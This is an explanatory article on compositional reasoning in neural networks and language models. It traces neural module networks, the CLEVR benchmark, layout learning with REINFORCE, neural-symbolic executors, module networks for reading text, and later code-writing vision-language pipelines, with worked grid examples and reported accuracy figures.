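# Compositional reasoning in neural networks and language models: from neural module networks to tool pipelines

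## Compositional questions, modules and programs

A compositional reasoning system is an AI system that answers a question in steps, using a separate part for each step. One part might locate the people in a photograph and another count them. The alternative is a single model that takes in the image and the question and returns an answer without calling on separate parts. Much of the research on both approaches concerns questions about images, where the steps are easy to see.

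### One question worked by hand

The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" comes from Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. It can be asked of a three-by-three grid with a red triangle in the top left cell, a blue circle in the bottom left and a red square in the bottom right. If "above" means higher up in the same column, five small operations answer the question.

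| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the red shapes | top left, bottom right |
| 2 | Find the circles | bottom left |
| 3 | Shift the result of step 2 upward | middle left, top left |
| 4 | Intersect the results of steps 1 and 3 | top left |
| 5 | Check whether anything remains | yes |

The reversed question, "Is there a circle above a red shape?", uses the same operations but applies the upward shift to the red shapes. The middle right and top right cells are above the red square, and no cells are above the red triangle. The circle is in neither cell, so the answer is no.

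A part such as "find" or "shift", with defined inputs and outputs and one step to do, is a module. The layout is the arrangement of modules for one question, including what feeds into what. A layout written as instructions that a computer can run is a program:

`check(intersect(find(red), shift_up(find(circle))))`

The innermost calls run first. Whatever runs the program on the picture, a Python interpreter for instance, is the executor.

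Each module in Andreas and colleagues' system is a small neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Inference is the later use of the trained system on new input. Most of these modules produce attention maps, whereas the hand method produces lists of cells. An attention map is a grid of numbers laid over the image, high where the image contains what the module detects, such as a circle, and low elsewhere. The numbers stay graded until the last module turns them into a yes or a no.

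### The principle of compositionality

The hand method relies on an old idea about language. The principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and the meanings of its parts, and that these two together settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), an entry last revised in November 2025, gives a formal version that goes back to Montague. For a rule that joins two expressions, $a$ and $b$, it comes to this:

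$$\text{meaning of } F(a,b) \;=\; G(\text{meaning of } a,\ \text{meaning of } b)$$

Here $F$ is the grammatical rule and $G$ is the corresponding operation on meanings. In the grid, let "circle" mean the set of cells that contain circles. For the rule that joins "red shape" to "above a circle", $G$ is intersection. The rule that puts "above a" in front of "circle" works on one expression instead of two, and its $G$ is the upward shift.

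Defenders of the principle point out that people understand sentences they have never encountered, and that someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can usually also understand "the cat chased the dog". Opponents cite cases in which the meaning of the whole seems to vary with the speaker's intentions or the setting while the meanings of the parts stay the same. System builders face this problem with spatial words. What counts as "behind" an object in a photograph depends on the camera's position, which can't be determined from a list of the objects and their colours.

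The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes versions of the principle for vision, planning and abstract reasoning. But the principle is about meaning, not how a machine should reach an answer. It doesn't rule out a single model that gets both grid questions right without splitting either one into parts.

### Single models and systems with steps

Most of this work began with visual question answering, in which a system must correctly answer a question about an image, with both question and answer in ordinary language. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected more than 760,000 questions about 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, and ten people answered each question. An answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it. Some questions require only recognition or counting ("How many slices of pizza are there?"), while others require background knowledge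 ("Does this person have 20/20 vision?").

A typical system for the task, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Question Answering*, describe it, has one network that turns the image into numbers and another that does the same for the question. A further component fuses the two sets of numbers, and a decoder produces the answer from the result. Such a system has components, but they are the same ones in the same order whatever the question. Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, write the contrast with a visual input $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$:

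$$\text{single model: } (v,q)\mapsto y \qquad\qquad \text{compositional system: } (v,q)\mapsto s_1,\ldots,s_n\mapsto y$$

The steps $s_1$ to $s_n$ may be symbolic operations, natural-language instructions or calls to other models. In the example of the red shape and the circle, $n$ is five.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and a vision-language model (VLM) is one that also takes images as input. Many VLMs now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ke and colleagues count these models as compositional because their reasoning steps can be read. However, the models don't call separate modules, and in that respect they remain single models.

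### CLEVR, a test made of coloured solids

Questions about ordinary photographs make it hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or guessing. If people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about snowy pictures, a model can answer "snow" without using the image. Andreas and colleagues also found that many questions about photographs needed only one or two pieces of information, so they did little to test a system's ability to combine steps.

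Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR*, a test designed to get around both problems. They named it partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Each image is a computer rendering of three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The designers ran into the trouble with spatial words, so they projected the camera's line of sight onto the ground and defined one object as "behind" another if it lay further along that line.

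A program generates each question and supplies the correct answer. "How many red things are there?" is paired with `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, which takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. The program runs on the scene graph, a full record of what is in the image and where. The generator rejects questions with no unique answer, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when several cubes fit. It also rejects that question when the scene has only one cube, because mentioning the sphere is then unnecessary. The generator used 90 templates to produce nearly a million questions about 100,000 images, and more than 853,000 of the questions are unique.

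The designers also balanced the answers within each template, which limits how well a system can do by guessing. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports 42.1% accuracy for always giving the most common answer to each type of question, 47.0% for a network that receives only the question, and 92.6% for people. A companion test, CLEVR-CoGenT, measures how well systems handle new combinations. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), it pairs colours with shapes one way in training and another way in testing, and keeps everything else the same.

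Because every CLEVR question comes with its program and every image with its scene graph, researchers can see which kinds of step a system gets wrong. They can also replace the system's vision with the scene graph, which amounts to perfect perception. But the dataset depicts a very small world, and the CLEVR paper warns that a hand-made system with the rules of that world built in might score well and be useless outside it.

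### Four choices every system makes

Whoever builds a system that answers in steps has to decide what its modules are. In 2015 they were small networks. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, gave their system VisProg 20 modules, including a face detector, image-editing routines and a module for arithmetic. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PyVision*, supplied only Python with its standard scientific and image libraries, and had a VLM write any other code a question needed.

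Systems also differ in how they arrange the modules. Andreas and colleagues used a grammar parser and fixed rules for turning its output into a layout. The parser failed on the long questions in CLEVR, and the 2017 system of Johnson and colleagues replaced it with a neural network trained to translate questions into programs. VisProg uses a general language model with examples in its prompt, the text the model receives as input. Gupta and Kembhavi illustrate the method with translation: after "good morning -> bonjour" and "good day -> bonne journée", the model continues "good evening ->" with "bonsoir". VisProg's examples pair instructions with programs, so the model continues a new instruction with a new program. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3, gives 10 to 100 as the usual number of examples. The model's weights don't change.

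Systems also differ in whether the arrangement can change midway. VisProg's language model writes the whole program without receiving the image, and an interpreter then runs it line by line. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) is an in-between case because its language model writes full Python, with loops and conditions. Its program for "Drink with zero alcohol" goes through the drinks in the picture and returns the first one that a language model classes as alcohol-free. Which lines run depends on the picture, but every possible path is in the program from the start. In PyVision, the VLM writes some code, receives the output and only then writes the next piece, so it can change its plan in response to something unexpected in the image.

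The last choice is when the modules are created. Training may produce them, people may supply them ready-made, or a model may write them while it is answering a question. A model can also write modules before inference. In *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026), a model writes a solver for a whole family of puzzles, tests and revises it on examples with known answers, and then freezes it for use on new questions.

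### From 2015 to 2026

*PyVision-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models that write their own Python tools over several turns. In *Vis2State*, Jin, Liu and Qian (2026) have a VLM write a description of each puzzle and a program that solves the puzzle as described. For a puzzle about pushing boxes, the description records the positions of the walls, the player, the boxes and the goals. The model corrects the description if it has misread a wall, and the program if it has got the legal moves wrong.

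| Date | System | Modules | Who arranges them | Change midway? | When the modules come into existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Andreas and colleagues | small neural networks | grammar parser and fixed rules | no | in training |
| 2017 | Johnson and colleagues | small neural networks of generic design | trained network | no | in training |
| 2022 | Gupta and Kembhavi (VisProg) | pretrained models and ordinary functions | language model, from examples | no | before deployment |
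| 2023 | Surís and colleagues (ViperGPT) | pretrained models behind Python functions | language model, in full Python | only along branches already written | before deployment |
| July 2025 | Zhao and colleagues (PyVision) | Python code | VLM | yes | during inference |
| February 2026 | *PyVision-RL* | Python code | VLM trained for the purpose | yes | during inference |
| October 2026 | Liu and colleagues (VisualCoding) | one tested solver per puzzle family | a model, in advance | no, but a general agent takes over if the solver's answer fails a check | before deployment |
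| November 2026 | Jin and colleagues (Vis2State) | five image-inspection tools and a solving program | VLM | yes | tools before deployment, program during inference |

Published comparisons of these systems don't always agree, mostly because their labels combine several design choices. Zhao and colleagues do not label ViperGPT a "dynamic workflow", although it writes a new program for every query. They also say that MM-REACT, in which ChatGPT calls vision models, lacks a multi-turn framework. Ke and colleagues, however, describe MM-REACT as returning each vision model's output to ChatGPT, which then chooses the next action, and by that description it takes several turns.

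Some of the field's recent work does not fit the table. The survey by Ke and colleagues, which covers work up to June 2026, ends its history with VLMs that inspect parts of an image, plan and check themselves without external tools.

### Advantages that researchers claim

Advocates of composed systems make four claims that recur from 2015 onward. All of them are open to test.

One is reuse, since a module that finds circles can serve every question that mentions a circle. Surís and colleagues also expect an improvement in any one module to improve the whole system directly, but this can happen only if the improved module's output still works with the modules that depend on it.

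Johnson and colleagues argued in 2017 that a model should be able to work out "person touching a bike" from "person", "touching" and "bike", even if that combination never appeared in its training data. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly is called systematic generalization. A layout for the new phrase is easy to write, but a "touching" module trained on hands and tables may not work on hands and handlebars. Researchers can find out only by keeping some combinations out of the training data and testing the model on them.

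Composed systems are also supposed to be open to inspection. When ViperGPT is asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, its program finds eight muffins and two children and divides. If it had answered three, a reader could check the two counts to see which was wrong. Surís and colleagues go further and write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", where faithfulness means that the visible steps actually produced the answer. The interpreter guarantees that the code ran, but not that the eight things the detector returned were muffins. Code can also be hard to read against a picture. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) objects that general-purpose code tends to hide coordinates inside variables and loops.

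The claim that these systems need less data requires the most care, because it covers two different savings. The 2017 system of Johnson and colleagues reached 88.6% on CLEVR with only 9,000 example programs, but its modules were still trained on a large set of images, questions and answers, so it saved the labour of writing programs. ViperGPT needs no training for a new task, but its language and vision models had already been trained on very large collections of text, code and images, which a fair count of the data should include.

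## Neural module networks

A neural module network is a neural network built for each question from smaller networks, called modules, that are shared across questions. Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in 2015. Much later work tried to improve its weakest part, the step that turns a question into a layout of modules.

### Five types of module

Each training example has a question $w$, an image $x$ and an answer $y$. The system consists of a set of modules, each with its own weights $\theta_m$, and a layout predictor $P$, which turns a question into a layout. For a new question it works out $P(w)$, connects the modules as the layout prescribes and runs them on the image. The last module gives a probability to every possible answer, so the assembled network computes

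$$p(y \mid w, x;\ \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of all the modules together. Inference produces new wiring but no new weights.

Modules exchange three kinds of data: images, attention maps and labels. A label here is a set of probabilities over answers.

| Type | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attend` | image | attention map | `attend[dog]` marks the dogs |
| `re-attend` | attention map | attention map | `re-attend[above]` shifts the marked region upward |
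| `combine` | two attention maps | attention map | `combine[except]` keeps what only the first map marks |
| `classify` | image and attention map | label | `classify[color]` gives the colour of the marked region |
| `measure` | attention map | label | `measure[is]` decides whether anything is marked |

The word in brackets identifies one instance of the type. Instances such as `attend[dog]` and `attend[red]` do the same calculation at every position in the image, but each has its own weights. A word that never appeared in training therefore has no trained `attend` module.

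The `measure` module doesn't need the image because the values in an attention map don't have to add up to one. If a picture contains no circles, every value in the circle map can stay low, so the map alone can show that there are none.

### From grammar to layout

Andreas and colleagues predicted layouts using an existing parser and hand-written rules, without training a predictor of their own. The Stanford Parser turned each question into a dependency parse, a tree recording which words depend on which others. The rules then kept only the part of the tree near the question word, dropped words such as "the", and reduced the rest to dictionary forms. This turns "What color is the truck" into `color(truck)` and "What is standing in the field" into `what(stand)`, which omits the field.

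The position of each word in the simplified tree settles its module type. Leaves, which have nothing below them, become `attend` modules. An internal node becomes `re-attend` if it has one input and `combine` if it has two. The root becomes `measure` for a yes/no question and `classify` for any other. By these rules `color(truck)` turns into `classify[color](attend[truck])`, and "Is there a red shape above a circle?" turns into

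`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

This layout has five modules and a depth of four, because its longest route, which starts with the circles, passes through four modules.

### The red-shape question in numbers

On the grid from the previous section, with its red triangle (top left), blue circle (bottom left) and red square (bottom right), trained `attend` modules might produce the following maps, whose values are invented for the example:

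$$
\text{red}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0.0\\0.0&0.0&0.1\\0.1&0.0&0.8\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.0&0.0\\0.0&0.1&0.0\\0.9&0.0&0.2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The circle map is slightly wrong, with a 0.2 on the red square. Suppose that `re-attend[above]` has learned to give each cell the highest value found below it in the same column, and that `combine[and]` has learned to take the smaller of two values:

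$$
\text{above(circle)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0.2\\0.9&0.0&0.2\\0.0&0.0&0.0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{and}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0.0\\0.0&0.0&0.1\\0.0&0.0&0.0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Only one cell has a high value, 0.9, and `measure[is]` turns that into a high probability for "yes". The small error on the red square has no effect because nothing red is above it. For the reversed question, "Is there a circle above a red shape?", the same operations leave no value higher than 0.1, so the answer is "no".

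### Training the modules together

Nobody tells `attend[red]` to look for red. Its name is only a label, and at the start of training it could as easily become a detector of squares. Andreas and colleagues train all the modules at once, by adjusting $\theta$ to raise the probability of the correct answers:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(w,x,y)} \log p(y \mid w, x;\ \theta)$$

Sharing weights across questions pushes each module to specialize. `attend[red]` is used in every question that mentions something red, each time with different other modules, and detecting red is the behavior that works for all those questions. Some modules appear in far more questions than others, so the training method, AdaDelta, sets a separate step size for each weight.

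The full system also contains an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the question one word at a time and predicts an answer without using modules. It compensates for information that the parser's rules discard. For example, "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". The LSTM also learns which answers are likely in general. If the picture is poor, "brown" is a sensible guess at the colour of a bear and "green" is not. The system's final prediction is a weighted geometric average of the answer probabilities from the LSTM and the module network.

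### Results on photographs and on shapes

On the VQA photographs, the modules did poorly without the LSTM, scoring 42.7%, below the 48.8% of an earlier LSTM that was given only the question. With the LSTM, they scored 54.8%, against 53.7% for the best earlier system, which combined an LSTM with image features. On the final test set, the scores were 55.1% and 54.1%. The combined system did well on questions about objects and attributes but fell slightly behind on yes/no questions, which Andreas and colleagues attributed to the modules fitting the training examples too closely (overfitting).

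Questions about photographs also required little composition. The training set produced 66,549 different layouts from 1,995 module instances. Most of this variety came from vocabulary, and no layout had more than four modules or a depth greater than three.

Andreas and colleagues therefore built SHAPES, a set of 244 yes/no questions about 15,616 images of coloured shapes. The questions needed only eight module instances, combined into 164 layouts with up to six modules and a depth of up to five. The network scored 90.6%, compared with 65.3% for the earlier kind of system and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. However, the layouts were better than a parser would have supplied. SHAPES includes a correct parse of every question, and *Learning to Reason*, a later paper from the same group, states that the 2015 network used those parses in both training and testing.

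The parser often failed on real questions. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and judged 80–90% of those for simple questions about properties to be correct, but the parser did worse on complicated questions. For example, it extracted `be(people, likely)` from "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Question Answering: A Survey of Methods and Datasets*, called parsing the bottleneck of the method because it fixes the structure of the network and later steps cannot correct a mistake.

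### Learning to choose the layout

One remedy is to train the layout predictor too. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, using only questions, answers and the images or databases the questions referred to, with no examples of correct layouts. However, the parser still supplied between three and ten candidate layouts, and the trained part only ranked them.

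Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, removed the parser from inference. Their system, N2NMN (End-to-End Module Networks), generates a layout the way a translation model generates a sentence. One LSTM processes the question, and another outputs the module names one by one, in an order from which the system can rebuild the tree. N2NMN also replaces separate modules such as `attend[red]` and `attend[dog]` with a single `find`, so a new adjective no longer requires a new module. At each step, `find` receives an average of the question's word vectors, weighted towards the words that matter for that step.

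Such a predictor is hard to train with gradients. A gradient lists how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The predictor's weights affect the error only through the layout it chooses. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the layout the same, so the error doesn't change. Occasionally it switches the choice to another layout, and the error jumps. Neither case provides a gradient that training can use.

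The standard way around this is REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992. The predictor samples a layout at random according to its own probabilities. If the resulting network does well, training makes that layout more likely. Let $p(l \mid w;\theta)$ be the probability of layout $l$ for question $w$, and $\tilde L(\theta,l)$ the error of the network built from it. The quantity to lower is the average error:

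$$L(\theta)=\sum_l p(l \mid w;\theta)\,\tilde L(\theta,l)$$

There are far too many layouts to add up. But $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so the gradient of this sum is itself an average over sampled layouts, and $M$ samples $l_1,\ldots,l_M$ are enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big[\big(\tilde L(\theta,l_k)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(l_k \mid w;\theta)+\nabla_\theta \tilde L(\theta,l_k)\Big]$$

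The term on the right is the ordinary gradient, which trains the modules. The term on the left trains the predictor, and $b$ in it is a running average of recent errors. If $b$ is 0.7 and a sampled layout gives an error of 0.2, the factor in front is −0.5, and a step that lowers $L$ raises the probability of that layout. An error of 1.4 would give +0.7 and make the layout less likely. Subtracting $b$ doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all layouts always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. It does make the estimate less noisy, which matters because Hu and colleagues used a single sample per question.

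Trained from scratch, N2NMN reached 96.2% accuracy on SHAPES. On CLEVR, which has long questions, it reached 69.0%, about the same as a single model with attention (68.5%). Training from scratch was hard because the layout predictor had to find good layouts while the modules in them were still learning from bad ones.

So Hu and colleagues first trained the layout predictor to copy example layouts while the modules learned to answer. They made the examples by applying hand-written rules to the programs that come with CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions. This gave 78.9% accuracy. They then continued training with REINFORCE, without the examples, and accuracy rose to 83.7%. The second stage helped most with questions that compare the colours of two objects, where accuracy rose from 52.5%, close to chance, to 82.8%. The hand-written layouts were not the best ones for these modules. In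 one case, the trained predictor inserted a `filter` module that the rules had left out, and this module removed stray attention from the background before the comparison.

### A program generator and an execution engine

Johnson and colleagues published a similar design in the same year. Their program generator, written $z=\pi(w)$, translates the question into a program $z$, and their execution engine, $y=\phi(x,z)$, assembles the modules that the program names and runs them on the image. (Used on a new question, the generator simply takes the most probable function at each step.)

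Their modules are far less specialized than those of 2015. Nearly all of them share the same internal design, taking one or two blocks of numbers as input and producing a block of the same size. Each block has 128 values for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. No module has to produce an attention map. A classifier turns the last block into an answer. Because the blocks are all the same size, any valid program yields a network that runs, and adding a function to the vocabulary requires no new engineering. If the generator writes too short a program, the system uses the image for the missing inputs, and if the program is too long, it ignores the excess.

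The generator first learns to translate questions into programs from a small set of annotated examples. It is then frozen while the modules train on all the questions and answers, using the programs it produces. Finally, REINFORCE trains both together, rewarding the generator when the answer is right. With 18,000 annotated programs the system scored 95.4%, close to the 96.9% it reached with all 700,000. CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, so the 18,000 cover at most 4% of them, and the generator can't have memorized the rest.

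But Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) report in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that without any programs, this system's training does not converge on anything useful.

CLEVR's questions come from templates, so Johnson and colleagues also tested their system on questions in people's own words. They paid crowdworkers to write questions about CLEVR images that would be hard for "a smart robot", and called the resulting dataset CLEVR-Humans. The system trained on CLEVR alone answered 54.0% of these questions correctly. After its generator was trained further on human questions, without being given their programs, it answered 66.6% correctly, nine points more than the best single model in the comparison. It learned to map an unfamiliar word such as "box" to a module it already had, but it often failed when a question needed a skill that none of its modules had.

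### Soft layouts

Sampling layouts is one answer to the missing gradient. The 2018 paper by Hu and colleagues takes another: it avoids choosing. Their system, Stack-NMN, runs every module at every step and averages the results. At step $t$ a controller reads the question and gives each module $m$ a weight $\lambda_m^{(t)}$, with all the weights adding up to one. If $A_m^{(t)}$ is what the system's memory would hold after running module $m$, the memory passed to the next step is

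$$A^{(t+1)}=\sum_m \lambda_m^{(t)}\,A_m^{(t)}$$

Suppose two maps have values of 0.2 and 0.8 in some cell. The `And` module takes the minimum, 0.2, and the `Or` module takes the maximum, 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on `And` and 0.3 on `Or`, the blended value is 0.38. If a lower value would reduce the error, the gradient shifts weight towards `And` smoothly and without sampling.

The memory is a stack. Each module takes its inputs from the top and puts its result back on top, so a `Compare` module can use two maps made at different steps. When a question is short, a module that does nothing fills the unused steps.

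Stack-NMN reached 93.0% on CLEVR without example layouts and 96.5% with them. Part of its lead over N2NMN may come from using a newer network to extract image features. After training without layouts, the controller put more than 98% of the weight on one module at a typical step. When Hu and colleagues forced it to use only the highest-weighted module at each step, accuracy fell by three points, to 90.0%. Blending modules mattered mainly during training. The finished system behaves much like one that picks a layout outright, but it has to run all its modules at every step.

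Hu and colleagues also tested on real photographs, where example layouts made almost no difference. Accuracy was 66.0% with them and 65.5% without on the original VQA dataset, and 64.0% with and 64.1% without on its successor. When a question needs only one or two steps, there is little room for error in the layout.

### A symbolic executor

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, replaced the trained reasoning modules with ordinary Python code. Their system, NS-VQA, first uses neural networks to turn the image into a list of objects with shape, size, colour, material and position. An LSTM turns the question into a program, as in the 2017 systems, and deterministic Python code runs the program on the list of objects.

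The gradient problem remains because Python functions are not differentiable, so Yi and colleagues also use REINFORCE. The feedback is better than in N2NMN, where a correct layout could get a bad score because the modules had not yet learned their tasks. In NS-VQA the functions are correct from the start, so a correct program gives the correct answer whenever the object list is accurate, and REINFORCE only has to train the question parser.

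This greatly affected the number of programs needed. Yi and colleagues drew the same number of annotated programs from each of CLEVR's 90 question templates. After REINFORCE, accuracy was 74.4% with one program per template, 89.5% with two, and 99.8% with three, or 270 programs in all.

Some of the work that NS-VQA saved had to be done elsewhere. To train the part that reads images, Yi and colleagues rendered 4,000 new pictures with CLEVR's own software and recorded the outline, attributes and position of every object, labels that the other systems didn't use and that photographs rarely have. They also wrote the executor's functions for CLEVR's questions. The result is close to the hand-made system that CLEVR's designers had warned about. Its advantage nearly vanished on CLEVR-Humans, where NS-VQA scored 67.0% and the system of Johnson and colleagues 66.6%, with 18,000 programs each. Executing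 a program correctly helps little if the program doesn't match the question. NS-VQA also worked on scenes from the video game Minecraft, but only after Yi and colleagues had built a new training set of images, questions and programs. It scored 87.3% with 500 annotated programs, and most of its errors came from objects that were largely hidden.

The table lists these systems' CLEVR results from 2017 and 2018. The papers used different image features and, in some cases, different test questions, so a gap of a point or less means little.

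| System | Layouts or programs supplied in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 modules, retrained by Hu and colleagues in 2017 | one per question | 72.1% |
| N2NMN (2017) | none | 69.0% |
| N2NMN (2017) | one per question | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues (2017) | none | did not converge |
| Johnson and colleagues (2017) | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues (2017) | 18,000 | 95.4% |
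| Johnson and colleagues (2017) | about 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Stack-NMN (2018) | none | 93.0% |
| Stack-NMN (2018) | one per question | 96.5% |
| NS-VQA (2018) | 270, plus 4,000 fully labelled images | 99.8% |

By 2018, FiLM and MAC, two single models that used no programs, had reached 97.6% and 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR, so accuracy on that benchmark was no longer a reason to prefer modules.

### Module networks for text

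Paragraphs of text were a harder test, since neither the passages nor the questions came from templates. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, worked with DROP, a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic. One of their examples is "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", asked about a report of an American football game. The program is

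`relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`

`find` marks every mention of a field goal, `filter` keeps those in the second quarter, `find-max-num` selects the one associated with the largest number, and `relocate` shifts attention from that goal to its kicker. The attention maps cover the words of the passage instead of the cells of an image. Other modules handle numbers, dates and differences between dates, and the parser is restricted to programs in which each module's input has the correct type.

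To train these modules by gradient, Gupta and colleagues had to make even "take the largest" a smooth operation. Their solution is to imagine drawing $n$ numbers at random from the module's current beliefs and to ask how likely each number is to be the largest drawn. For numbers in increasing order, $N_1, N_2, \ldots$, that probability is

$$P(\max = N_j)=P(x\le N_j)^n-P(x\le N_{j-1})^n$$

They set $n$ to 3. If the module gives the lengths 20, 35 and 50 yards probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula changes them to about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.49. The longest kick now has the highest probability, and a small change in any input still makes only a small change in the output.

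Learning everything from answers alone failed for the same reason as on CLEVR, and also because in real text a wrong program often happens to give the right answer. Instead of sampling programs, Gupta and colleagues added up the probability of the correct answer over the most likely ones. They used simple patterns to obtain programs for 2,000 of the 20,000 training questions and, for 1,000 of these, the numbers or dates that intermediate modules should find. They also added a training objective that rewarded modules for looking for a number, date or name within about ten words of the event it belongs to. This objective helped most. In one version of the system, it raised the score from 57.3 to 73.1 F1, a measure of how far the given answer overlaps with the correct one. The version built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, could not be trained without it.

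That version scored 77.4 F1, against 76.5 for MTMSN, the best comparable network without separate modules. The module network was much better at comparing numbers (92.7 to 85.1) and worse at counting (55.7 to 61.6). Its overall lead was larger when both systems had only 10–25% of the training data. But Gupta and colleagues had used opening words to pick questions their modules would cover, about a quarter of DROP. When they added a module for addition and subtraction and used the whole dataset, the module network scored 65.4 and MTMSN scored 72.8.

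### Why the inventories did not scale

Most of the mistakes on the full dataset came from missing modules. "How many languages each had less than 115,000 speakers in the population?" needs a module that filters items by a numerical test, which someone could write. "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" needs a tally for each player, compiled from mentions scattered through the text. "How many points did the Packers fall behind during the game?" needs the other team's score, which isn't mentioned in the question. Gupta and colleagues write that it isn't clear how to design interpretable modules for the last two questions.

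A missing module can damage the other modules as well as cause errors on the questions that need it. When the training data include such questions, the other modules adapt to answer them correctly and become worse at their intended functions. This is why Gupta and colleagues trained on a selected part of DROP.

A catch-all module can handle questions that the other modules can't. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) adds one to the DROP system, `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the passage without intermediate steps. It also adds modules for addition and subtraction. Gupta and colleagues had warned that a network trained with few example programs may send questions through a catch-all module even when the ordinary modules could answer them, so that its layout no longer explains much. The 2020 paper also set out to measure a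 separate problem, whether modules perform the functions they are named for. Other researchers continued to add modules one skill at a time. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (2022) reports a gain of 17.7 F1 points on a new subset of DROP that includes arithmetic questions.

More modules would not have fixed every error. When asked how many touchdown passes Tom Brady threw in the season, the system counted the passes mentioned in the paragraph, even though the paragraph stated the total. The question's wording suggests counting, and only the passage shows that looking up a number is enough. A layout based on the question alone can't take that into account.

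Johnson and colleagues found in 2017 that a fixed set of modules was too limited, even within CLEVR. The question "What color is the object with a unique shape?" can't be expressed as a program in their vocabulary, because no module finds unique shapes. They suggested adding loops and conditions instead of another module, so that a program could go through the shapes, count the objects of each, and stop at the shape that occurs once. They left open how a network could learn to write such programs from few examples. In 2023, ViperGPT avoided this learning problem by using a language model that could already write Python.

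## Whether composed systems handle new combinations

A system that has learned to find circles and to find red things should be able to find red circles, even if its training pictures contained none. Researchers tested this prediction in controlled experiments between 2016 and 2019, and it held only under conditions that a working system may not meet. Later studies test the same prediction on language models, which took over writing layouts.

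### What counts as a new combination

Systematic generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, make the idea precise enough to test. They describe each problem by a list of attributes, $P=(p_1,\ldots,p_K)$. Let $\Omega_{\text{supp}}$ be the set of descriptions that occur in training, and $[\Omega_{\text{supp}}]_k$ the values that attribute $k$ takes there. Mixing these values freely gives

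$$\Omega_{\text{CP}}=[\Omega_{\text{supp}}]_1\times\cdots\times[\Omega_{\text{supp}}]_K$$

If the combinations in the training set, $\Omega_{\text{supp}}$, are only red spheres and blue cubes, the set of all combinations, $\Omega_{\text{CP}}$, also contains red cubes and blue spheres. Some combinations make no sense, so the tester chooses a set between $\Omega_{\text{supp}}$ and $\Omega_{\text{CP}}$. A model that is correct on $\Omega_{\text{supp}}$ generalizes compositionally if it is also correct on the new combinations in the chosen set.

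A high score on an ordinary test set is weak evidence that a system can handle new combinations. CLEVR's test questions are new, but they come from the same generator as the training questions and have the same mixture of colours, shapes and phrases. A model that has memorized which of these go together would therefore not score any lower.

Longer questions are a separate difficulty. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues trained their module network only on CLEVR questions with short programs. It scored 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones, while a single model with the same training scored 64.3% on the long ones. The program generator tended to pick out the right objects and then stop too early. Further training on questions of all lengths, without programs and with the modules frozen, raised the score on long questions to 77.8%. This suggests that the modules already worked in many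 longer layouts and that the generator had been the main obstacle.

### The argument for modules

The argument is that questions are compositional, and that a system whose layout mirrors the question will use the same module wherever the same phrase occurs. A new combination should then need no further training, because the modules are already trained and only their arrangement is new.

CLEVR questions are compositional by design, but answering them often takes less composition than their wording suggests. If a picture has two cubes, both brown, a model can answer "What colour is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. In the CLEVR paper, Johnson and colleagues pruned each question's program to the shortest version that gave the same answer on its picture. On questions about an object's attributes, the error rates of the systems they tested rose with the length of the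 pruned program but had no visible relation to the length of the full one.

It is even less certain that shared modules lead to correct answers. A module may fail on inputs unlike those it received in training, and the system must still choose the right layout for a question of a new form.

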